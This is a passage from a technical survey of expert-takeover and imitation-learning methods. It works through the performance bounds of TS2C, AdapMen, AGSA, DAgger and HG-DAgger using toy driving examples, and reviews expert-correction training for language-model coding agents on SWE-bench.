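The guarantee follows from the performance-difference lemma, by which only the steps left to the agent can open a gap between the joint policy and the expert. On those steps the rule keeps the average advantage at −ε or higher. In the worst case,

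J(b) − J(μ) ≥ −ε − γε − γ²ε − … = −ε/(1 − γ)

On the toy road, the flawless instructor with a tolerance of 0.1 lets the learner drift in the centre, where drifting loses exactly 0.1, and takes over at the edge, where drifting loses 10. The guaranteed return is 10 − 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the actual return is 9.47.

This sum puts no upper limit on the joint policy's return. If the agent finds a better action than the expert's, the advantage is positive and the return can exceed the expert's. Takeover rules based on similarity to the expert limit the return from above as well as below.

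Xue and colleagues also point out that their bound contains 1/(1 − γ), whereas the bound for likeness contains 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. But the two tolerances have different units. A tolerance for likeness limits how much the action probabilities can differ at one step, while a tolerance for value already includes the consequences for all later steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single action can lose up to 100 in value, so ε may already include much of the missing factor of 100.

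The main text of their paper gives a stronger bound, which limits the loss to (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), where β is the takeover rate weighted by how much the expert and agent disagree. The proof moves 1 − β outside the sum without justification, and the appendix also states the bound without that factor. Suppose the expert takes over on 10 per cent of steps, where the two policies disagree completely, and leaves the agent the other 90 per cent, where their action probabilities differ by only 1 per cent. Then 1 − β is about 0.08. But a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous action can easily cause a loss of ε, so the total loss can be 0.9ε/(1 − γ), about eleven times what the stronger bound allows. The bound would be valid if 1 − β were replaced by the discounted share of steps left to the agent, without weighting by disagreement.

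The rule can also let through rare disasters because it averages over the agent's choices. Suppose a learner on the toy road drifts at the edge on one visit in 25. Drifting there loses 10, so the average loss is 0.4. An instructor with a tolerance of 0.5 never takes over, and the car eventually ends up in the ditch. An instructor who judged each proposed action separately would stop every such drift, and the floor could be proved the same way.

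### When the value estimates are wrong

Xue and colleagues prove their bound for exact values, but TS2C has to estimate them. The following extension is not in their paper. If no estimated action value is off by more than δ, the true loss at a step can be ε + 2δ, and the rest of the proof is unchanged:

J(b) ≥ J(μ) − (ε + 2δ)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the joint policy's return can fall short of the expert's by up to:

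| Tolerance, ε | Exact values | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 140 | 220 |

Xue and colleagues set ε to 1.2 and γ to 0.99 in their driving experiments, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 120 even with exact values. They show their returns only as curves, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, report an average undiscounted return of 497 for their best agent in the same simulator. Their recorded expert trips lasted about 270 steps on average, and a car that earned 497 evenly over 270 steps would have a discounted return of about 170.

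If the expert in TS2C did as well, the floor would be about 50 with exact values. With δ = 0.5, the shortfall could exceed the whole return, so the guarantee would be empty. (Counting losses over only 270 steps makes little difference, lowering the two allowances from 120 and 220 to 112 and 205.) The comparison is rough because the two groups used different test routes. But other agents in this simulator earn much less. The best agent Xue, An and Yan trained with inexperienced people averaged 264 before discounting.

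An agent would lose the full 120 only if it lost 1.2 at every step without ever triggering a takeover. Xue and colleagues found that changing ε had little effect on performance, which suggests that their agents stayed far from this worst case, so the theorem explains little of their good results.

A tolerance does help when the estimates are unreliable. The expert takes over only if the apparent loss exceeds ε, so the true loss must exceed ε − 2δ. If ε is at least 2δ, the expert never overrides an action that is actually better than its own. With a tolerance of 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the expert might override actions that are up to 0.8 better. Such overrides would not lower the floor, but they would stop the agent from improving on the expert.

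Errors that shift the estimates for all actions in a state equally do no harm. If every estimate is 50 too high, the differences between them are still correct, so δ only has to cover the error that remains after subtracting the shared part.

In the pruning theorem, δ was relative to optimal values, which the designer usually can't observe. Here the error is relative to the value of the expert's own driving, which is easier to check. The designer can take an action in a simulator, let the expert finish the trip, and compare the average return over many trials with the estimate. However, this only tests the states the designer thinks to try.

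### Disagreement between ten value networks

Before the agent starts training, the expert drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, so that it visits a wider range of situations. Ten neural networks with different starting weights learn action values from this driving. The expert then takes over if the average of the ten estimates shows a large enough loss in value, or if the variance of the estimates for the agent's action exceeds 2.5. High variance suggests that the agent has reached a situation that the networks' training data barely covers.

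This second trigger cannot weaken the guarantee, because extra takeovers add nothing to the performance gap, even if the expert performs poorly in unfamiliar situations. The loss from entering such a situation is attributed to the earlier action that led there, which the rule should have caught if the estimates were good enough.

A variance of 2.5 still allows considerable disagreement, since the standard deviation is about 1.6. If the ten errors were independent, their average would have a standard error of 1.6/√10, or 0.5. An error of that size accounts for 100 of the possible shortfall of 220 in the table.

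The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the networks have the same design and learn from the same driving, and each update's target includes the average of all ten estimates. The variance doesn't reveal an error that all ten networks share. If the expert never drove on ice during the warm-up, all ten could extrapolate from dry roads and agree on the wrong value.

The published training procedure appears to contain a shared error of this kind. The target applies the random noise to the expert's later actions as well, so the networks estimate the value of a noisier driver than the one who will take over. All ten networks would therefore probably underestimate the real expert's outcomes in situations that require precise steering.

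Low disagreement doesn't mean that a situation is safe, either. In an example from Xue, An and Yan, a simulated car was pointing in the wrong direction, but uncertainty was low, so a rule that relied on disagreement left the agent in control. They argue that dangerous regions can become familiar after a few visits, and that uncertainty depends more on how complicated the surroundings are than on how dangerous they are.

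The guarantee does not cover the warm-up. The warm-up noise has a listed variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7, while steering only ranges from −1 to 1. That much noise is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road the warm-up could be more dangerous than the training that follows.

### The floor is only as high as the expert's return

The safety guarantee in the TS2C paper depends on the expert's performance, although the abstract describes it as substantial and unaffected by that performance. The bound starts from the expert's return, so the guaranteed return is low when the expert is poor. On the toy road, an instructor who always drifts never takes over from a learner who also always drifts, because neither expects to do better than the other. The car ends up in the ditch with a return of 0.9, which still satisfies the theorem.

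The rule may also stop a good plan that only the agent can carry out. In the example of the car behind a slow vehicle, following earns 50 in total and overtaking earns nearly 100. Suppose that if the cautious expert took over just after the agent pulled out, it would brake and merge back, losing 2 in reward. By the expert's values, pulling out is then worth 48 and following is worth 50. With ε = 1.2, the expert takes over, although the agent could have earned almost 50 more by overtaking. A tolerance of 2 would let the agent pull out but raise the possible shortfall from 120 to 200.

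The agent in Xue and colleagues' simulation did overtake, so its expert must have expected a reasonable outcome from each step of the manoeuvre. The expert is more likely to take over when a plan requires several unusual steps in a row, because it must approve each step as if it had to finish the plan itself.

### Trading violations for reward

To include safety, Xue and colleagues subtract a penalty η for each violation from the reward and apply the same takeover rule to the combined total. If C is the expected discounted number of violations, the combined return is J − ηC. Putting this into the floor and rearranging gives

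C(b) ≤ C(μ) + ε/(η(1 − γ)) + [J(b) − J(μ)]/η

The last term lets extra reward offset extra violations. Suppose η is 20, the same as the simulator's reward for reaching the destination. With ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the middle term allows six more discounted violations than the expert commits. If the joint policy also earns 50 more reward than the expert by overtaking slow cars, the bound allows another 2.5 discounted violations.

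This exchange is reasonable if the violations are minor, such as scratched bumpers, and the designer has set the right penalty for them, but it does not limit harm. SAILR instead bounds the chance of failure without reference to reward.

Raising η to 200 cuts the two allowances to 0.6 and 0.25. But the networks then have to predict penalties ten times as large, so their errors are likely to grow too. If δ rises in proportion to η, the part of the bound that comes from estimate error, 2δ/(η(1 − γ)), stays the same.

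### Strong, medium and weak driving experts

Xue and colleagues took their experts from three stages of one training run, which gave them a strong, a medium and a weak driver. As in the EGPO experiments, the agents trained on 100 scenes and then drove alone on 50 new ones. The reward depended on speed and distance, with a bonus of 20 for reaching the destination. Each crash or lane departure counted as one violation. The researchers ran every experiment four times.

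With all three experts, TS2C's agents settled at a similar level of performance within 200,000 steps. They clearly outperformed the medium and weak experts, which agents trained with EGPO or Importance Advising did not. In Importance Advising, the expert takes over whenever the available actions differ widely in value, whatever the agent was going to do. TS2C also had fewer violations during training than either method.

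With the weak expert, the guarantee would have permitted a very poor joint policy. The agents did well because they could learn from the environment's rewards and the expert rarely took over. Its takeover rate fell quickly once the agents started driving and averaged under 5 per cent of steps, while the rate under EGPO stayed high.

Agents helped by an expert of medium ability also earned more reward in tests and had fewer violations in training than agents that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. TS2C worked with experts trained in three ways, including imitation. It also outperformed soft actor-critic on a simulated pendulum and two simulated walking robots.

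Some further tests removed or replaced parts of the method:

- Using the likeness rule instead of the value rule made performance poor.
- Both the set of ten networks and the penalty for causing takeovers were important to the results.
- Changing the variance threshold made little difference.

The takeover rule therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over EGPO. But every expert in these experiments was a program, and its driving was scored by the same reward that the value networks learned to predict. A person's expected return is harder to estimate, and many real tasks have no numerical reward.

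### Valuing a chess move by who plays next

Chess websites store billions of games with their results, which makes it possible to estimate how well a person will do. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 256 million positions from online games. The network predicts a player's next move and the likely result of the game from the position and the player's rating, a standard measure of strength.

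In the experiments, a program takes over from a human player for single moves. One version plays the move that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, would play. That move is best if perfect play follows. The other version, called Valuemax, plays the move with the best expected result if the person plays on at their usual level. The two can choose different moves because a strong attacking move may be worthless to someone who can't finish the attack.

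If the program can take over only once, Valuemax is the right rule, because the person plays every later move. In simulated games from 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, Valuemax's moves did over 2 per cent better than Stockfish's for fairly weak players, rated 800. For very strong players, rated 2400, the advantage was about 0.3 per cent.

Valuemax's estimates assume that the person plays all the later moves, which is false if the program can take over repeatedly. Narayanan and colleagues tested repeated takeovers by simulating 2,560 whole games for each combination of rating, rule and threshold. For players rated 800, Valuemax remained better than Stockfish until the program was making about half the moves. For players rated 2400, it lost its advantage once the program made more than about one move in twenty.

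TS2C has the opposite mismatch. It estimates the value of the agent's action by assuming that the expert will drive for the rest of the trip, although the agent controls more than 95 per cent of the steps. This assumption becomes less accurate as takeovers become rarer.

There is still a good reason to use the expert's values rather than the agent's. The expert does not change during training, so TS2C can learn the expert's values once, in the warm-up. The agent's values change with every update, and early in training they are very low almost everywhere because the agent drives so badly.

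The two choices also lead to different guarantees. The performance-difference lemma applies to the player's advantages as well as the expert's. The player's moves have an average advantage of zero, and the program takes over only for a move with a positive advantage. With exact values, the combination is therefore at least as good as the player alone, however often the program takes over. Narayanan and colleagues do not give this argument. TS2C guarantees roughly the expert's return but gives no guarantee relative to the agent's.

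Narayanan and colleagues also tested single takeovers on 20 real players, who finished 600 games. They chose positions in which their network predicted that Valuemax would do at least 20 percentage points better than Stockfish. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax moves, by more than 35 points in the weakest group. There was no difference for the strongest players.

So the network was seriously wrong about how strong players would continue, even with so much data. The results are also weak evidence about the method's average benefit, because the researchers selected positions where they expected a large effect. Each game had only one takeover, so the only evidence about repeated takeovers comes from simulation.

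### AdapMen: a tolerance that adjusts itself

The tolerance ε is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on how good the agent currently is. Liu and colleagues' method, AdapMen, compares values as TS2C does but adjusts the tolerance during training. Its agent receives no rewards and learns by copying the actions the expert takes while in control.

Liu and colleagues consider tasks that last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. They call the tolerance p. By the same argument as before, the joint policy's return is at least the expert's minus pH. They also bound how far the agent alone can fall short of the expert:

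J(μ) − J(π) ≤ pH + q · e · H²

Here q is the share of steps under takeover, and e is how often the agent still fails to copy the expert in those situations after training. The first term covers mistakes the expert allows. The second covers mistakes the agent has not yet unlearned, each of which could worsen the outcome by up to H.

Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and e is 0.001. If p is zero and the expert is always in control, the bound is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, which equals the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. If raising p to 0.05 reduces takeovers to 5 per cent of steps, each of the bound's two terms is 50 and the agent loses at most 100.

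A higher tolerance increases the first term and reduces the second, so AdapMen aims to keep them equal by setting p = q · e · H. It calculates p from the previous training round's takeover rate and copying error. In Liu and colleagues' driving experiment, both the tolerance and the takeover rate fell as the agent improved.

The adjustment has a drawback for safety early in training. Both q and e are highest at the start, so the expert tolerates the largest losses when the agent is at its worst. Liu and colleagues say that the floor of pH ensures safety while the agent learns, but the floor offers the least protection at this stage.

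The bound on the agent alone also assumes that learning from the corrections doesn't change what the agent does in situations where the expert didn't take over. This would be true of a table with a separate entry for each state, but training a neural network on one situation can change what it does in others.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the quality of the value estimates matters. The expert had its own value network from its training, and they compared this with estimates learned from only five recorded trips. They also ran several other methods:

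| Method | Average return in the driving simulator |
|---|---|
| AdapMen with the expert's own value network | 496.6 |
| AdapMen with values estimated from five trips | 396.7 |
| Copying the expert's driving, with no takeovers | 376.2 |
| DAgger, in which the expert labels every state the agent visits | 366.2 |
| EnsembleDAgger, which uses disagreement as a trigger | 197.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 21.6 |

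With the poorer estimates, AdapMen's return fell by a fifth, and it lost most of its advantage over plain copying. But those estimates came from conservative Q-learning, which produced a very poor driver when used alone. Estimates too poor to drive by can still help decide when the expert should take over, because the expert then chooses the action.

When no value estimates are available, AdapMen can instead use an upper limit on the loss, which is the difference between the two policies' action probabilities multiplied by the number of steps left. This did about as well in the driving task. But it is again a likeness rule, so it would stop an agent from doing something unusual but better. That matters less for AdapMen than for TS2C, because AdapMen's agent is only trying to match the expert.

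Finally, a person replaced the expert program. All the methods did worse, and plain copying lost 75 per cent of its performance. AdapMen lost relatively little and finished best. A method that let the person decide when to take over did only slightly better than plain copying, even though it used more of the person's actions than AdapMen did. Liu and colleagues conclude that people's judgement about when to intervene is unreliable and that an objective rule is important. Only one person took part, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

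### AGSA: learning when to hand over

TS2C needs a reward to learn from, and a person may not be able to state one. In Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), Xue, An and Yan replace the fixed takeover rule with a second learning program, the gate, which learns from a person's feedback when to hand over control. Each handover works as follows:

1. The gate asks the person to take control.
2. The person says whether the request was justified.
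3. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, four in the experiments.
4. The person says whether this stretch of driving went better than their previous one.

A reward model learns to assign higher total rewards to the stretches that the person preferred. The gate uses these rewards and the person's judgements of its requests to estimate the long-term value of handing over and of leaving the agent in control. It hands over when the estimated value of handing over is higher.

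Both estimates assume that the gate will keep switching between the agent and the person as it does now. This assumption removes the mismatch in TS2C and the chess experiments. If the agent can finish an overtaking manoeuvre that the person would abandon, the estimated value of leaving the agent in control includes the benefit of finishing it.

The agent never copies the person, who may drive badly. It receives a reward of −1 for the step before each handover and 0 for every other step.

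Xue, An and Yan prove that

J(b) ≥ max{J(μ), J(π)} − 2ε_r/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_r is the largest error in the reward model for any single step. The floor is now the better of the expert's and the agent's returns, so a weak expert no longer lowers it once the agent does better than the expert. But the allowance for error is much larger. A reward error of ε_r at every step can add up to ε_r/(1 − γ) in a value estimate. The gate compares two such estimates, which doubles the error, and it may choose wrongly at every step, which multiplies the error by another 1/(1 − γ).

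At γ = 0.99, the joint policy can lose up to 20,000 times ε_r. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing once ε_r reaches 0.005. Limiting the loss to 10 would require a reward model accurate to 0.0005 at every step, far more accuracy than one could expect from a few thousand comparisons between short stretches of driving. The theorem also assumes that the gate learns from the reward model alone and can switch at every step. In the experiments, the gate also learned from the person's judgements of its requests, and each handover lasted four steps.

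Xue, An and Yan give a lower bound of J(μ) − 4ε_r/(1 − γ)² on the return of the agent acting alone. A simpler argument halves the loss to 2ε_r/(1 − γ)². If the agent never triggers a handover, the joint policy is the same as the agent's policy, so the bound on the joint policy also applies to the agent. This argument requires the gate's estimates to reflect the agent's current behaviour, which is difficult while both are still learning.

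In tests on three simulated robots, programs of varying skill replaced the person. AGSA had the highest average score on all three. Removing the comparisons between stretches of driving reduced performance more than removing the judgements of the gate's requests. However, the simulated feedback came from the true rewards and from value estimates based on them, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the method works with mistaken feedback.

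Xue, An and Yan also recruited students with little or no experience of the driving simulator. To imitate remote operation, they added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation. In two of the comparison methods, RLIF and Proxy Value Propagation, the person watches throughout and decides when to take over. RLIF also penalizes the step before each takeover. Each method trained for 20,000 steps and had three runs:

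| | AGSA | RLIF | Proxy Value Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that required the person's attention | 7,900 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations during training | 51 | 63 | 64 |
| Success in tests | 40% | 19% | 17% |
| Violations per test episode | 5.8 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

AGSA's agents reached the destination about twice as often and demanded 60 per cent less of the person's attention. In a survey, participants also found AGSA less stressful. The agents were still far from safe without the person, with nearly six violations per test episode. Part of the gap in violations between AGSA and RLIF may be due to the distance driven, because a car that fails early has less opportunity to hit anything.

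On one of the simulated robots, extending each handover from four steps to ten also cut AGSA's average score from 94 to 31. Xue, An and Yan suggest that longer stretches of imperfect control can end the attempt early and lead the agent into situations it would not meet by itself.

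## Imitating the expert's corrections, from driving to language-model agents

AdapMen's agent learns by copying the expert, which is called imitation learning. This approach suits tasks in which an expert can demonstrate good behaviour but nobody can write down a numerical reward for it. Its guarantees cover how well the agent performs once the expert is gone, but not how much harm occurs during training.

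### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, uses recordings of an expert doing the task to train the agent to predict the expert's action in each state. But the recordings contain only states that the expert reached. After one mistake, the agent may be in a state unlike any it has seen, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much return an agent can lose by imitating an expert imperfectly. Suppose a task lasts H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, and the agent chooses a different action from the expert with probability e in the states the expert visits. The agent's return can then fall short of the expert's by up to H²e. Until its first mistake, the agent is on a path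 the expert could have taken, so the chance that it makes any mistake is at most He. A mistake can lose the agent all the reward it would have earned, which is at most H.

On the toy road, recordings of the flawless instructor show only the centre of the lane. Suppose two learners both copy them well and drift in the centre only once in 1,000 steps. One of them drifts again at the edge, and the other steers back. Their average losses, without discounting, are:

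| Length of trip | Learner who drifts again at the edge | Learner who steers back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.8 | 0.01 |
| 200 steps | 18.7 | 0.02 |

Doubling the length of the trip almost quadruples the first learner's loss but only doubles the second's. More recordings of the same kind would not help the first learner, because the instructor never visits the edge.

### DAgger: labels where the agent goes

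Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in states that the agent reaches by itself:

1. The expert does the task, and the agent trains on the recordings.
2. The agent does the task. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies a label, which is the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and retrains the agent on the whole set.
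4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the designer keeps the version of the agent that does best on validation data.

In step 2, a weighted coin toss can assign some of the steps to the expert, whose share of control shrinks from round to round. These takeovers stop a poor early agent from filling the data with states that a better agent would never visit, and are unrelated to danger. In the simplest version, the expert has no control after the first round.

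The guarantee for the agent acting alone is

J(μ) − J(π) ≤ u · H · e + a constant

Here e is the error rate of the best single policy the agent could have learned, measured over the states from all the rounds, and u is the most the agent can lose from one wrong action if the expert drives afterwards. The proof uses the performance-difference lemma. If the agent disagrees with the expert on a share e of its own steps, it does so eH times on average in an attempt of H steps, and each disagreement loses at most u, measured by the expert's value function. The constant covers the gap between the best policy and the one that training finds.

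In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task with an error rate of 0.001, behaviour cloning has no useful guarantee. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, DAgger's bound is 5 plus the constant. This improvement depends on several conditions:

- **Recovery has to be cheap.** The limit u must hold for every action in every state the agent reaches. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as H, and the bound is H²e again.
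- **The agent must be able to imitate the expert.** If no policy it can represent agrees with the expert in most of the collected states, e stays large.
- **Training has to be "no-regret".** Averaged over the rounds, the agent's error must approach that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues derive this from a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally lack.
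- **The expert's average share of control has to approach zero.** If the expert controls each step with some fixed probability, the joint policy's states can differ from the agent's by up to 2H times that probability, on the scale from 0 to 2. In a task of 1,000 steps, this limit means something only if the expert controls less than one step per attempt on average.
- **There must be enough rounds.** The number needed is roughly proportional to uH with unlimited data in each round. With a fixed number of attempts per round, the proof needs a number proportional to u²H².

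The first condition does not hold for the dangers that most takeover schemes are meant to prevent. On the toy road, drifting at the edge loses all the remaining reward, so u is nearly H. DAgger may still teach the learner to steer at the edge, but only after the car has been in the ditch.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering for a kart on a floating track, and the agent drove one lap per round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more of the person's laps because they were so similar. After 15 rounds, DAgger's agent never fell off the track. An earlier method that learned a random mixture of policies still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

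In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned agent often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the recordings. DAgger's agents got stuck too, but the expert then labeled those positions with the actions needed to get free. These agents covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long. Halving the expert's share of control each round worked slightly better than removing it after the first round (3,030 units against 2,980).

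DAgger also collects more labels than the first set of recordings contains, which could explain some of its advantage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares the two approaches with equal numbers of labels. With 26,373 labels each, an agent trained on the expert's own states succeeded in 66.7 per cent of tests and one trained with DAgger in 87.8 per cent. With 111,555 labels each, the figures were 78.8 and 90.7 per cent. So most of the benefit came from which states were labelled rather than the number of labels.

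### HG-DAgger: the human decides when to take over

A program can easily label states while something else is driving, but people find this hard. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that drivers rely on feedback from the car, which they don't get if their steering wheel has no effect. If control switches at random, the car seems to respond with a delay, and the expert may overcorrect. Collecting labels this way can also be dangerous, because a half-trained agent is driving a real car.

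In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the expert takes control when the car seems to be in an unsafe state, drives it back to safety and then returns control. The program records labels only during these takeovers, adds them to an initial set of demonstrations and retrains the agent after each round.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. All the agents started with behavior cloning on 10,000 expert labels and received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or continued behavior cloning. DAgger's agent became erratic in the later rounds, when the expert had less control, possibly because the delay made the expert's labels worse.

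Kelly and colleagues then repeated the test with a real car and simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples, about a kilometre of driving, HG-DAgger's agent had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's agent collided once and left the road once, while the cloned agent collided once and left the road six times. But a kilometre without a collision is consistent with a true rate of up to three collisions per kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

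The program also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The agent was a set of neural networks, and the program recorded how much they disagreed each time the person took over, then averaged the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the agent started in states where disagreement was above the threshold than in states where it was below. The threshold therefore reflected risk in this task, but networks can also agree when there is danger, as with the wrong-way car in Xue, An and Yan's example.

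### What DAgger's guarantee loses

Kelly and colleagues prove no guarantee for HG-DAgger, and DAgger's guarantee does not carry over to it, because DAgger measures the agent's errors in every state the agent visits. If labels come only from takeovers, nobody measures the errors that the human lets pass, and training does not correct them. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) makes the same distinction and adds that HG-DAgger needs someone who watches constantly and reacts quickly.

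The labelled states are also different, because in a takeover of 50 steps the agent reaches only the first state by itself, and the expert's driving leads to the other 49. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that methods of this kind nevertheless tend to do well in practice. The expert's share of control also need not approach zero, because it falls only if the agent improves or the expert becomes more tolerant.

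AdapMen's bound gives some idea of how much this can hurt performance, because it also assumes that labels come only from takeovers, and one of its terms again grows with H².

On the toy road, the loss can be small. Suppose the flawless instructor takes over only at the edge, and a learner that always drifts is trained only on the labels from those takeovers. The learner starts steering at the edge but still drifts in the centre. Its discounted return without the instructor rises from 0.9 to 9.47, out of a possible 10, even though it disagrees with the instructor on half of all steps. When trained on rewards alone, the learner learned nothing about the edge from the same takeovers. Human gating therefore works well as long as the mistakes the human lets pass do little harm.

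Some later methods also use the steps where the expert did not take over. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes one that treats those steps as evidence of good behaviour and penalizes the states just before a takeover.

### A stronger model finishes the job

Language-model agents face the same problem in software tasks. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning, issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and receives the output. Fixing a bug can take up to 80 turns. The whole history is part of the agent's state, so an early mistake affects everything the agent does later. The agent works on an isolated copy of the code, so here the expert takes over to produce training data, not to prevent harm.

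Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, first checked whether the problem occurs in practice by comparing the histories of agents trained by behaviour cloning with those of their expert. The gap grew sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept widening afterwards.

In one method, the agent starts the task and a stronger model, the expert, takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert sees the history but gets no hint that another model produced it. In one run, the agent spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the expert then found and fixed. The agent trains only on the expert's turns.

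Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original DAgger. A weighted coin toss determines whether the agent or the expert acts in each turn, and the expert labels every turn either way. They also tried a version in which control switches once, from agent to expert.

| | Lauffer and colleagues | Li, Qiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained on expert runs | Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters |
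| Experts | SWE-agent-LM-32B for the small agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the large one | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Training tasks | 4,121 tasks for the small agent; 2,308 for the large one, with more added later | 2,338 real GitHub issues |
| Runs kept for training | Those that passed all the tests and did not get stuck in repetition | Those that ended with a valid submission, correct or not |

Both groups used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. Lauffer and colleagues' main results for the 32-billion-parameter agent were:

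| Further training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

Corrections worked best when mixed with full expert runs. The smaller agent solved 20.8 per cent of the issues, compared with a published 15.2 per cent for a model of the same size trained only on full expert runs. Training the large agent on its own successful runs made it much worse.

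The joint policy, in which the expert finished the runs, solved 62 per cent of the main set of training tasks, while the large agent alone solved 36 per cent.

Li, Qiang and colleagues compared several training methods on 466 issues, after leaving out 34 that they could not set up. One method was on-policy distillation, in which the agent works alone and learns from the probability the expert assigns to each piece of text the agent writes.

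| Training method | 4-billion agent | 8-billion agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the expert's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One switch from agent to expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The gains over the strongest alternative are modest in both studies, at 17 to 20 issues. Each gain is less than one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results being compared as independent, though all three gains are in the same direction. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, because reinforcement learning used only 293 training tasks.

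Neither method has DAgger's guarantee. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lacks it because the expert's turns take the run away from the states the agent would reach on its own. They also collected the corrections only once, so the data became outdated as the agent changed.

Li, Qiang and colleagues describe an expert share that decays towards zero, as the theorem requires. In their experiments, however, the share was 100 per cent in the first round, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the last three. At 60 per cent, the agent has only about a one in 10,000 chance of acting for ten turns in a row, so the training data contains hardly any long stretches of the agent's own mistakes. For runs of 40 turns, the theorem gives a meaningful limit on the expert's influence only when the expert's share is below 2.5 per cent.

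### Starting from the agent's mistakes

The expert's help is most useful when the agent has produced the history and the expert produces the entire next action. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied the source of the history and the source of the next action separately, using three language models in four environments, in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. The expert was a copy of the agent with extra guidance about the task, so it was no larger or better trained.

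The success rate was highest in 10 of the 12 combinations when the agent wrote the history and the expert wrote the action. It was lowest in all 12 when the agent wrote both and the expert only commented on each piece of text.

Part of the reason is that about 84 per cent of the agent's histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with 14 to 19 per cent of the expert's, so the agent's histories offered many more chances to show a recovery. When Gao and colleagues restarted trained agents from histories containing mistakes, the agents trained on such recoveries were the best at correcting the error and finishing the task.

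Half-finished actions explain the rest, since the share of sensible continuations fell from 80 to 56 per cent with the smallest model when the expert had to continue a command the agent had half written. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) gives a related reason to let the expert act in tool-using tasks. Once a bad command has produced a misleading result, advice about later words cannot recover the run that would have followed a good command.

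The expert can also become less reliable as the agent's history gets longer. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the quality of the expert's guidance in on-policy distillation collapses late in the agent's own attempts, and that the collapse comes earlier as training continues. Lauffer and colleagues saw no such decline in the range they tested. Corrections that began at turns 16 to 30 led to 32.6 per cent of issues being solved, compared with 31 per cent for those that began at turns 0 to 6, a difference of only eight issues.

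### Which corrections to keep

A software task has tests, so a program can discard every run in which the expert failed. Lauffer and colleagues did this, but some bad runs still passed the tests. In these, a model had repeatedly read files or run the same command before solving an easy task. They also removed any run with three consecutive identical commands or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

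This filter removed under 4 per cent of the large agent's runs, but without it the agent solved 36.4 per cent of issues instead of 40. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, the small agent solved 11 per cent of issues without the filter and 17 per cent with it. Training the large agent only on the expert's turns was just as important. When it was also trained to copy its own turns, it solved 31.8 per cent, so almost all the benefit of the corrections disappeared.

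Discarding failures wastes the expert's work on them. On a harder set of tasks that Lauffer and colleagues added later, only 12 per cent of the corrected runs passed the tests. Earlier work cited in *LLM4Cov* (2026) found that keeping only successes also fills the data with easy cases.

Failed runs can still contain useful corrections. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares several ways to spend a fixed budget on an expert model:

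- **Short and unfiltered.** The expert takes over at a random turn for a few turns, and the program keeps the result without checking whether the task succeeded. This beat the best result from full demonstrations on a question-answering benchmark and a command-line benchmark, at 20 and 83 per cent lower cost.
- **Complete and successful.** The expert finishes the task, and the program keeps only successes, as Lauffer and colleagues did.
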